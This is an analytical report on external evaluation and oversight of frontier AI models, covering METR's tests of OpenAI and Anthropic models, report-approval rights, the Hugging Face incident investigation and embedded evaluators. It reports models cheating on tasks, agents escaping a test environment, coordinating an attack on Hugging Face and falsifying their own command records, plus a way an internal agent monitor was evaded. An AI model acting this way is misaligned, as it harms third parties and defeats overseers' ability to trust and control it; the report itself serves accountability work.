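- **November 10:** OpenAI answered the most critical questions on the checklist.
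- **November 11:** METR learned that the November 7 checkpoint was the final one.
- **November 12:** It learned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint, and that it should ideally run its tests again.
- **November 14:** It sent OpenAI a preliminary report.

METR therefore had nine weekdays between first access and the draft, and only three of them, counting the first and last days, came after the warning about the bug. It used results from after the warning except where it was clearly discussing the early checkpoint. METR could keep working until it published on November 19, but that was still very little time to repeat an evaluation of 170 tasks. The bug was probably not a deliberate tactic, since software that is about to ship has bugs and OpenAI did tell METR about this one.

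METR estimated the time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It read the reasoning in 81 transcripts and found no sign that the model had considered underperforming. The sample was small, and METR hoped to examine the reasoning across all its main tests in future. OpenAI had provided the visible reasoning without "zero data retention", its promise not to keep copies of what a tester sends. An evaluator that wants to reuse secret tasks has good reason to limit how many it sends without that promise, though METR didn't say whether this was why the sample was small.

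Much of METR's conclusion depended on OpenAI's answers to the checklist. OpenAI stated, among other things, that:

- nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities
- it hadn't directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning
- it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically
- it knew of no evidence that would directly contradict METR's core results.

METR assumed these statements were true and wrote that it hadn't verified them. It could hardly have checked them from outside, since the evidence for most of them would be in OpenAI's training records and internal test results. The assurances are still useful, because a company takes a bigger risk by putting a false statement in writing than by failing to mention something, and a specific question can bring up a problem nobody had thought to report.

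METR (2026) had most of the kinds of model access in Charnock and colleagues' lowest level when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI provided the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards) and the raw chain of thought. It also sent updated answers to a risk questionnaire and a guide for outside assessors on setting up its coding software. METR didn't say how many days it had.

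The better access didn't produce a better measurement, because Sol cheated more than any public model METR had tested with the same basic software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated such attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
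| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR didn't consider any of these a robust measurement. It still concluded, from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied, that Sol's abilities in software and research weren't significantly beyond the state of the art. It therefore didn't believe that Sol met the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) made the stronger claim that Sol didn't reach even the lower "High" threshold. METR's published summary supports only the weaker claim, though a reader who knew only that METR had evaluated the model might think it had confirmed the stronger one.

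Sol misbehaved fairly openly, and METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported this, since more dangerous tendencies would then probably come to light too. If a later model misbehaves less, it may have improved, or it may have learned to evade the monitoring. No amount of time with the model would settle which. METR wrote that telling the two apart requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which a traditional pre-deployment evaluation doesn't include.

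| Model | Time | Version tested | Raw chain of thought | Information from OpenAI | Main limit METR faced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and o4-mini | 15 days | Earlier checkpoints | Not mentioned by OpenAI | Some internal test results | Sandbagging might not show in outputs |
| GPT-5 | Not given by OpenAI | Early checkpoints | Yes | Answers to a checklist | Relied on OpenAI's assertions |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Two weeks | Early and final checkpoints | Yes, for a sample | Answers to a checklist | Couldn't verify the answers |
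| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not given by METR | Final checkpoint and "railfree" version | Yes | Questionnaire and set-up guide | Cheating left no robust measurement |

### Why a low score doesn't establish a safe limit

A capability score is better evidence of what a model can do than of what it can't. A model that completes a dangerous task without cheating can do that task, but a model that fails may either lack the ability or have an ability that the evaluator didn't find a way to bring out. The less time the evaluator had, the weaker the evidence from a failure may be.

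Models sometimes fail because a task is faulty. During the Codex-Max evaluation, METR's staff read many of an earlier checkpoint's failed attempts and found seven tasks that were ambiguous or relied on tools the model didn't have. Excluding those tasks raised the estimated horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR expected that removing other faulty tasks would raise it somewhat further. It also pointed out that the procedure is biased, because staff looked only at failures and so wouldn't find tasks that were too easy to pass. Finding either kind of fault requires people to read the attempts, which takes days.

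The software around a model also affects its score, because it controls what the model remembers between steps, which tools it can use and when it has to stop. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored unexpectedly low on a set of puzzle games until the company let it keep its earlier reasoning and compress its history when that grew long. Its score then tripled. Sol solved all six levels of one game in which no model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

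OpenAI had a strong incentive to keep trying to improve its own model's results, and it knew what the settings did. An outside evaluator looking for a dangerous ability needs either the same information or enough time to experiment. More experimenting doesn't always help, though. When METR ran Codex-Max with OpenAI's own coding software, the model did worse than with METR's usual set-up.

Evaluators may also have time for too few attempts. Suppose a model can carry out a certain cyberattack in 5% of attempts, and each attempt is independent. An evaluator with time for ten attempts has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of seeing no success. With 100 attempts, that chance falls to 0.6%.

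The evaluator doesn't know the true success rate, but after *n* attempts without a success, it can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). That limit is about 26% after ten attempts and 3% after 100. A 3% success rate would still be enough for a criminal who can try as often as he likes. The limit also applies only to the set-up that the evaluator used, not to the same model with better tools.

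Charnock and colleagues pointed out that deeper access can make up for some of the missing time. If a model picks the dangerous answer to a multiple-choice question 30% of the time, an evaluator who can only read its answers needs hundreds of them to measure that rate accurately. An evaluator who can see the probabilities the model assigns to each answer needs only one query. This works less well for a long task with thousands of steps, and Charnock and colleagues warned that different kinds of access can't generally substitute for each other. Evaluators also usually need more time to make use of deeper access. For example, a week is too short to make much use of a large set of documents.

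To argue that a model is safe, an evaluator therefore needs a margin for error. In its report on Codex-Max, for example, METR projected forward from the rate at which OpenAI's models had been improving. It made pessimistic assumptions and allowed for the possibility that OpenAI already had an equally good model in-house 60 days earlier. The projected horizon for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes. METR then used 20 hours as a conservative upper bound, more than seven times what it had measured. It judged that even a model with that horizon wouldn't be able to speed up AI research more than tenfold or survive on its own outside human control, the two dangers it was considering.

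This is a much better argument than pointing to a low score. But it assumes that there has been no sudden breakthrough, and METR relied partly on confidential information from OpenAI to justify the 20-hour figure. The argument also covered only six months. By the following June, the confidence interval for GPT-5.6 Sol extended to 40 hours even when METR counted every cheating attempt as a failure.

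### Anthropic and the government institutes

Anthropic's evaluators have had short deadlines too. Charnock and colleagues report that outside testers had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Sonnet 4.5. Apollo, which tests models for deception, found low rates of it but was concerned that the model might have recognized that it was being tested, which would make the low rates much less reassuring.

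A year later, METR (2026) had longer with Claude Opus 5.5, but its ten business days were still only half the 20 in the European code. It ran five tasks and called the evaluation preliminary. METR wanted to know whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. It stated that it hadn't tried to check whether Anthropic complied with its own safety thresholds or whether the model had particular alignment properties, so Anthropic's customers would be wrong to take the evaluation as general approval.

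Government institutes may have more leverage than a nonprofit, since a developer has more to lose by annoying a state. They have had deeper access in some respects. In 2025 OpenAI gave the US AI Safety Institute early versions of o3 and o4-mini to test their cyber and biological capabilities. The UK institute tested the same capabilities, as well as chemical risks and autonomy, and also received an early version of the safeguards.

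In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both given the two governments' institutes (the American one is now called CAISI) unusual access to their safety filters, including several versions of the filters, details of their design, their known weaknesses and the scores they produced. An evaluator with that information can test the known weak points instead of guessing where they are. Charnock and colleagues put this sort of access in their middle level, and it makes sense for companies to give it first to institutes that are used to handling secrets.

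But official status evidently didn't guarantee time, since the UK institute was one of the two evaluators that had less than a week with Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues found no company that had given an outside evaluator more than 20 business days, and no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a model with private weights. Their study relied on public information, so governments may have had undisclosed arrangements.

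In early 2026, Google and Meta joined Anthropic and OpenAI in a pilot in which METR assessed the risks from AI agents that developers use inside their own companies. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. Some of what the companies shared could be redacted from the public version, but METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

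### OpenAI's right to approve reports

OpenAI published its usual terms for outside evaluators in November 2025, along with excerpts from its contracts. Evaluators sign a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. In one excerpt, an evaluator may use its work for non-commercial research and publication if it discloses no confidential information and gets OpenAI's written approval first. Confidential information includes unreleased models, all their outputs, the evaluator's own work product and the terms of the contract.

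Another excerpt is looser. Its restrictions end after two years, except those on trade secrets, and they don't apply to non-commercial research on a version that OpenAI has released to the public. An evaluator with this clause could repeat its tests after the launch and publish the results without OpenAI's approval. But the public never gets a version without safeguards, and it doesn't usually get the raw chain of thought. Findings that depend on either would still need approval, and these are often findings that only an official evaluator could make.

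OpenAI's reasons are sensible but limited. It couldn't share non-public information with evaluators who were free to repeat it, and it wants to check that reports are accurate. It offers to pay all its outside assessors, saying that the field needs stable funding and that payment never depends on the results. Some, including METR, decline the money. That removes one source of pressure, but an unpaid evaluator still needs the developer's goodwill to get access to the next model.

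METR said in a note to its Codex-Max report that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI was checking for confidential information and wouldn't be approving conclusions about risk. It made no changes to its conclusions or tone as a result of the review, and it thought it "very reasonable" for developers to check reports for accidental leaks. But it said OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information, so the public shouldn't rely on the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR attached nearly the same note to its GPT-5.6 Sol summary seven months later.

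Lucas Sato, who works at METR, answered a question on the forum LessWrong about what METR had removed from its GPT-5 report. He listed further details and specific wording from the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report METR had sent to OpenAI on August 1, six days before it published. Sato wrote that none of this had affected METR's conclusions or tone.

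That is probably true. The items sound like supporting detail, and METR has a reputation to lose. OpenAI also let METR tell the public that OpenAI could have blocked the report, which a company intent on censorship would be unlikely to do. But readers can't judge whether OpenAI's assurances were firm or carefully hedged without seeing the wording, and they can see only the parts of the model's reasoning that METR selected.

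METR also imposes confidentiality rules on itself. It tells its staff not to comment on AI developers based on non-public information, gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and lets only the researchers on an evaluation see what the model writes. Developers trust METR with unreleased models partly because of rules like these. The rules also make METR's staff unlikely to answer someone who asks what they privately think of a company's safety work.

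The pymetrics contract shows that a company can protect its secrets with a narrower right, since it let pymetrics remove proprietary information but not block the report. OpenAI has more to lose from disclosure, because pymetrics was already selling its product, while an unreleased model may be worth billions. A developer and an evaluator may also disagree about what is confidential, and disclosure can't be undone. But a right to redact secrets and correct errors would cover every reason OpenAI has given, without a right to block conclusions.

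### Anthropic's veto

Anthropic's formal terms have been no less restrictive. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR drafted its summary, which Anthropic could review and edit. METR then signed off on the version that went into the system card. Letting the company edit is an odd way to produce an independent summary, although METR could presumably have refused to sign off. METR disclosed the arrangement at the top of the page.

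Anthropic has been more open in another kind of exercise, in which METR reviews the company's written argument that a model is safe. In March 2026 Anthropic gave METR the full text of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the work people gave it, including five passages withheld from the public, four as intellectual property and one for public safety. METR assessed each passage in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). It thought that publishing any of the five would have some downside for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding, but that some information from one passage could be released with little downside. METR reported that the hidden text hadn't had much influence on its conclusions.

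This solves much of the problem with redactions, because someone who has read the full text can tell the public whether the company removed a trade secret or something embarrassing, which the public can't judge from the redacted version. That depends on the reader being independent and the company handing over everything it has cut.

METR next reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that argued that Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR could draw on the five passages from the sabotage report and on new non-public material, including the questions in a staff survey. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish it, which made this review a harder test of Anthropic's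 tolerance of criticism than the previous one.

Anthropic had relied mainly on that survey, in which it asked 16 employees whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. The lowest answer they could give was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so it could cover a 40% chance, which is far above very low risk. Five employees first gave a different answer, and Anthropic followed up with them before reporting that no participant believed the model met the threshold. In its original review, METR (2026) objected that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR agreed with the overall conclusion only because of other evidence, such as its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research.

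Under the pilot arrangement, Anthropic had a general right to veto publication and a right to redact sensitive information, but it used neither. In May, METR published its original review along with a second version that took account of the corrections it expected Anthropic to make. The process had taken nine weeks, which was possible because the model was already public and no launch depended on the result.

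One published criticism doesn't prove that a veto is harmless, because the public wouldn't see a review that had been vetoed. But Anthropic also let METR say publicly, throughout the process, that it was reviewing the report. If the review had never appeared, people would have noticed and asked why. That makes a veto much harder to use, and a developer could give every evaluator the same permission without revealing any confidential information. METR wants to go further and limit Anthropic's control over future reviews to redactions.

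## What did OpenAI's terms allow in the Hugging Face investigation?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking problems escaped their test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another communicated through an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

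After publicly accepting responsibility on July 21, OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI safety, examine what the agents had done. Unlike ordinary pre-release testing, this work concerned something that had already gone wrong, and most of the evidence was on OpenAI's computers. The findings appeared on August 26 in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI set the dates, supplied the data and could redact the report. The investigators learned a lot about the agents, partly because they kept pointing out what was missing, but they learned much less about OpenAI.

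### Seven questions and eighteen days

The two sides agreed on the scope on July 29. The investigators could try to answer seven questions:

- Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them internally or only test them?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
- How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
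- Did they collaborate, and how?
- Did the benchmark they were working on, ExploitGym, contribute to the behavior?

OpenAI asked for the last question, which is reasonable. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way, and agents given impossible tasks had a reason to cheat. But the agreement didn't cover how the behavior arose during training. The investigators could therefore examine whether the benchmark contributed, a cause partly outside OpenAI, but not the role of training, which took place entirely within the company.

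The agreed window ran from June 26 to July 13. OpenAI said it chose June 26 because a model first gained administrator access to OpenAI's internal store of software packages that day, and July 13 because that was the date of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. The transcripts and Hugging Face's own account supported the end date. Checking the start date was out of scope. Nearly all the transcripts dated from July 7 or later, which may be why *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gave the window as July 7 to 13. One of the investigators gave the same dates in his summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026).

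The exclusions were long:

- the agents' use of unsanctioned message boards in training since May
- the compromise of OpenAI's own systems, which continued after July 13
- any attacks on other targets that weren't a step toward Hugging Face
- the extent of the security breach and the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards
- the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes
- whether the incident was part of a broader pattern
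- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

No small team could have covered all this in a few days. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company also engaged other outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. Still, most of the agreed questions are about what the agents did, and many of the excluded ones are about OpenAI's own actions.

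In late May, an internal OpenAI team noticed agents using a message board. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* lists this as one of several missed chances (Jackson and Ford, 2026). OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing this to the public, but the investigators had no mandate to ask who had known or why nobody had stopped the agents.

### Six days on site

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood did the work. OpenAI originally planned one two-day visit, from the evening of July 29 to July 31, but invited them back for August 5 and 6 and for August 15 and 16. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free credits for running OpenAI's models.

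The investigators spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and found them forthcoming. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems, so they had to ask for data, and OpenAI supplied more several times. It also let them process text ten times as fast, at up to 400 million tokens (word fragments) a minute.

The investigators couldn't use the unreleased research model that about 95% of the agents ran on. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

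That was a sensible precaution with a model that had just attacked another company. But a transcript shows only what an agent did under one set of conditions, and the precaution meant that the investigators couldn't test whether the model behaved the same way in a similar situation, perhaps with a solvable task or no other agents to talk to.

The investigators also had far more transcript text than they could read themselves. Many of the roughly 1,300 transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If they had averaged one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, one person reading full time would have needed about 30 years. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol was one of the models under investigation.

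Sol's results were often unreliable. It missed a large amount of data for an early chart and reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to describe events from the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent-looking description, and Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies in Sol's analysis, but they weren't confident they would have caught one.

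### How 285 transcripts became 1,300

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 80 transcripts that it had selected and about 150,000 entries from the message board. During the first visit, the investigators asked for more. They received about 200 further transcripts and, late on the last day, all 1.2 million entries, most of which were fragments of files.

OpenAI had found these roughly 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. This is a natural way to find attackers, but it's poorly suited to learning what the other agents were doing or how the attack grew out of their earlier work.

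In their first draft, submitted on August 1, the investigators wrote that they couldn't draw confident conclusions, partly because they didn't know how complete the data was. Two days later they proposed a broader dataset to OpenAI. They offered to go ahead without it as long as they could describe the gap. OpenAI chose that option, saying that the full data would take much longer to put together.

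On their second visit, the investigators estimated what share of the messages about the attack came from agents in their transcripts. They picked 100 messages at random, 15 of which concerned the attack, and could trace only three of those 15 to agents in the transcripts. With so few messages, the true share could have been anywhere from about 4% to 48%. OpenAI then ran the same test on about 300 messages, traced 25% of them, and estimated the true share at roughly 30% because the search had missed some.

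The investigators had therefore seen less than a third of the relevant activity. They warned in their second draft, on August 7, that they could be missing important events. OpenAI confirmed the problem five days later and invited them back.

This time OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board during the incident. Some were duplicates, so the total came to about 1,300. The investigators picked another 100 messages and traced 93 to the exact action that had produced them. They believed they had found the agent behind six more. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, although with a sample of only 100, the true figure could be close to 95%.

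All of the report's graphs and most of its analysis come from the larger set of transcripts. After the second visit, the investigators were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination was. With the new transcripts, they could see which agents wrote and read particular messages, and could follow large joint projects as they developed. They also discovered that in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, an agent had falsified the record of its own commands. The falsifications they found were small tests, but an earlier automated search for deception had missed them.

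OpenAI could have refused to provide any of this, and METR thought the broader data had greatly strengthened the report. The investigators' freedom to publish the limitations helped, because a company has a good reason to supply the rest of the evidence if it expects an outside report to reveal that it supplied only a minority.

### What OpenAI could remove

OpenAI agreed from the start that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work. OpenAI could redact any other non-public information.

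The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' raw chains of thought. OpenAI capped the public version at thirty, citing intellectual property. This is understandable, since unedited reasoning may help a competitor work out how a company trains its models. The investigators paraphrased some of the other excerpts instead and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. A good paraphrase conveys most of what a reader needs, but the agents often wrote cryptically, and the investigators marked parts of some paraphrases as uncertain, which readers can't check against the original text.

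OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the research model, along with various technical details. One redaction covers the investigators' reasons for lowering an estimate. They first calculated that technical resets had erased 7.5% of the agents' activity after the agents found the message board, but they thought this was too high and settled on 3% to 4%. The difference is too small to affect the main findings, but readers have to trust METR on the revision.

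In a "redaction summary statement" at the top of the report, the investigators say that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. The two sides tried to agree on wording to describe each redaction. If OpenAI had insisted on hiding something important without letting the investigators describe the gap, the investigators would have had to change the statement. METR had used almost the same sentence in its Frontier Risk Report in May, so readers may come to notice if it's ever missing.

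As in METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report, the people vouching for the redactions have seen the redacted material. But the statement covers only information that bears on conclusions the investigators reached, and it can't cover evidence they never saw. It also doesn't cover ordinary editing. OpenAI commented on several drafts, and in response the investigators corrected errors and changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. METR had reported no changes of tone after OpenAI reviewed its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation, so OpenAI apparently had more influence on the wording this time. Some of the edits to this report probably improved it, but readers can't tell which ones also softened it.

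OpenAI faced no similar scrutiny. It used the investigators' work in its own report, but they had no mandate to check its claims and didn't see the report before it came out, on the same day as theirs.

### Restraint to keep companies cooperating

METR said in a footnote that its work depends on strong relationships with companies. The investigators also knew that their report might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after future incidents. METR admitted that "these considerations impacted judgment calls we made" during drafting, editing and redaction, but it stood by its substantive claims and conclusions.

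This pressure arose because the investigators wanted the next company to invite them in, not because of any clause in the agreement. It would have existed even if OpenAI had given up its right to redact.

Some restraint by the investigators was defensible. OpenAI had given them access voluntarily, during a busy period and before its own inquiry had finished. If a blunter report had led every developer to refuse outside investigators, the public would have learned less about the next incident. The investigators could also reasonably word their findings tactfully, as long as they were strict about the facts.

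But emphasis matters in a 91-page report. Most people will read only the opening pages or a news story, and will judge the company partly by what the investigators chose to stress. METR didn't say which judgment calls it meant, so readers can't correct for them. It could have reduced the doubt by listing the kinds of changes it made for this reason, even without giving the original text. Since METR admitted making them, readers at least know that the wording may be kinder to OpenAI than it would have been if the investigators had never needed to come back.

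### What METR had asked for in July

The day before it agreed to these terms, METR published a proposal for investigating such incidents. METR wanted companies to keep systematic records of serious misbehavior by AI agents, and independent researchers to lead the investigations of the worst cases or at least review them in depth. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarizes the access METR thought these researchers would need. The August investigation fell short of the proposal in several respects.

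| | METR's July proposal | August investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Possibly weeks or months | Six days on site |
| Use of the models | All models involved, including in similar situations | GPT-5.6 Sol but not the main model |
| Records | Complete transcripts, or environments for reconstructing the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, nearly complete for the message board |
| Staff | Interviews | Nine researchers |
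| Training data | Searches for similar behavior | Excluded |
| Causes | Whether particular training runs encouraged the behavior | Only the benchmark's role |
| Company's fixes | Whether they would address the causes | Excluded |

For the most thorough investigations, METR also suggested removing parts of the training data and observing how the model's behavior changed. This test could show that certain data caused the behavior and didn't merely resemble it, but nobody could have run it in six days.

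METR had also written that a narrower initial investigation could give the public basic facts more quickly. Six of the seven questions closely matched ones in its proposal, so METR didn't abandon its own standard by accepting OpenAI's terms. But a narrow investigation doesn't replace a full one, and people may treat it as if it does if they forget what it left out.

### Did the terms prevent a real investigation?

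Jackson and Ford called the new details about the incident scary and the limits of the investigation "terrifying". The critics objected that the three investigators had six days, couldn't use the main model, and had to rely on another model involved in the attack to read the evidence. The investigators also couldn't ask the questions that would show whether OpenAI had been negligent. Some critics said that nobody should call the result independent, because OpenAI could redact the report and decide whether to invite the investigators again. They thought OpenAI got good publicity from an outside investigation without the scrutiny it should involve.

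Heidy Khlaaf, who left OpenAI in 2021 and is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, rejected the idea that intellectual property makes deeper access impossible. She pointed out that outsiders get access to nuclear and airplane systems even though the companies behind them have secrets too. This is a strong argument for letting investigators see training records in confidence, but a weaker one against limiting what they publish, since people who inspect secret systems usually have to keep the secrets.

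METR called the exercise an excellent precedent. It thought companies should bring in independent researchers early, and it praised OpenAI for answering questions and sharing more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. Outsiders almost never get to read the raw reasoning of a company's unreleased model at this scale. The terms also didn't force the investigators to play down the incident. One of them, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot and said it might be the last.

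This was a real investigation of the agents' behavior, though the critics are right that it wasn't an independent inquiry into the whole incident. OpenAI didn't stop the investigators from saying how limited their work was. OpenAI's own report also fairly described the work as a third-party assessment of model behavior, so this wasn't audit-washing. It would have been if OpenAI had claimed that METR had approved its safeguards.

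The value of this precedent depends on what other companies copy. If they copy the return visits and the raw transcripts, outsiders will learn more about future incidents than they used to. But a company could instead copy the original offer of two days and a selection of transcripts, and call that the industry standard.

### Which conclusions could the access support?

The evidence is strongest on what the agents did together. The message board is a separate record from the transcripts, which are nearly complete for the agents that used the board, and the two sources can be checked against each other. Only a very large error would overturn the finding that hundreds of agents coordinated an attack. The exact figure of 700 is less certain because it depends on Sol's classifications.

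The agents' reasons are harder to establish. In a sample of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, Sol classified 97 as interested in the software that would score their answers, but the investigators didn't have time to check these classifications in detail. Their broader conclusion, that the agents mainly wanted to learn how to fool the scorer, also fits the messages and excerpts they read themselves.

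Findings that something didn't happen deserve more caution. The investigators saw few signs that agents wanted to deceive humans, as opposed to automated checks, but they relied on automated searches, and an earlier search of that kind had missed the falsified commands. They acknowledged that they couldn't rule out much clearer cases of deception, especially if there were only a few. A few such cases could matter more than hundreds of ordinary ones.

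The access wasn't enough to determine whether OpenAI's fixes would work, whether its training had taught the models to behave this way, or how unusual the incident was. The last question became pressing in early September, when Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German wiki. Two days later, Fortune (2026) described further cases that outside researchers had found, including close to 30 edits that agents made between May and July to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher. OpenAI may not have known about all of these cases when it agreed on the scope with METR. But Representative Pat Ryan said that he and a colleague had written to ask the company about similar cases after the Hugging Face attack, and that it had refused to say whether it knew of any.

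## Do evaluators working inside a developer escape its control?

The Hugging Face investigators had six days on site, after the damage was done. Other evaluators wanted to start before anything went wrong and stay longer. An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works in a developer's offices or systems for a period, with some of the access that employees have. In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to host embedded evaluators, and by mid-November both companies had begun. These evaluators learn far more than testers who only query a model, and Anthropic has given up its veto over METR's reports. But each company can still remove evidence from the public reports, and OpenAI also decides most of what its evaluators may see.

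### Why evaluators asked to come inside

Outside evaluators have often tested only a model's final checkpoint, shortly before release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, September 29, 2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Most of the agents in that attack ran on a research model that OpenAI hadn't released.

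Apollo pointed to limits of testing a model's final checkpoint. Some of the worst risks may come from a developer's own use of a model, long before its public release. For example, a misaligned model might secretly run copies of itself on the company's computers or tamper with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the company as much as on the model. An evaluator can query a model for months without learning whether the company monitors all its agents or how staff respond to alarms.

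The remaining limit is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use and adjust its behavior. Apollo Research (2026) warned that a deceptive model with this ability could appear harmless during an evaluation and behave differently afterward. Earlier checkpoints may reveal more. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) cited research on one stage of training for OpenAI's o3, during which the share of cases where the model's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%. They also warned that a model can reason more about deception during training and then stop writing that reasoning down. An evaluator who saw only the finished model would miss the reasoning that was visible earlier.

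Apollo sells evaluations and would get some of this work, but good evidence already supports its argument. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. The system monitored activity that it classified as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR found that changing a single setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity, which made it much less likely to monitor that activity. METR also found a bug that left out subagents, the helpers an agent starts for part of a task. Testing the model itself would not have revealed either flaw, and METR called the first "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

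### What a developer risks

A company that lets evaluators work inside it has less control over what they learn. They may overhear conversations about unrelated projects, and Charnock and colleagues noted that employees may tell an evaluator things they haven't told their managers. This is useful for finding safety problems, but the evaluator may later work with a competitor.

Embedding evaluators also carries a legal risk. A court made the bank Capital One hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach, and a developer might worry that it would have to hand over an evaluator's notes in a lawsuit. As long as embedding is voluntary, a company that accepts these risks may do worse than a rival that keeps evaluators out.

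Charnock and colleagues think developers could manage most of these risks. Evaluators could use company laptops, leave their notes on site and agree not to join a competitor for a while. With strict enough terms, they might even be less of a threat to trade secrets than the company's own employees, who can often move directly to a rival. But they concede that developers will have to accept much of the risk to their reputations, since an evaluation that could never find anything embarrassing wouldn't give the public much assurance.

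### METR at Anthropic

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in September to give evaluators such as METR "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trained them. He compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks.

Anthropic announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that outside evaluators had started working inside the company. Six METR employees received access to internal AI tools, and Anthropic supplied their equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. Anthropic can't veto their reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require certain redactions. This is a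 real change from the spring, when Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of its risk report but didn't.

Anthropic explained that it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety. Some of that information could help malicious people, and some, such as how much computing power the company uses, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators who can read all of it can give the public their reasoned conclusions instead. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

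METR published its first results on November 5. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the work. METR assigned the equivalent of two or three full-time people to the assessment between August 12 and October 29, so most of it came before the October announcement. It held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but received free tokens, which it used mostly to analyze data.

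METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measure, Anthropic's version of an index that combines benchmark scores, was rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, though it was quite unsure of that figure.

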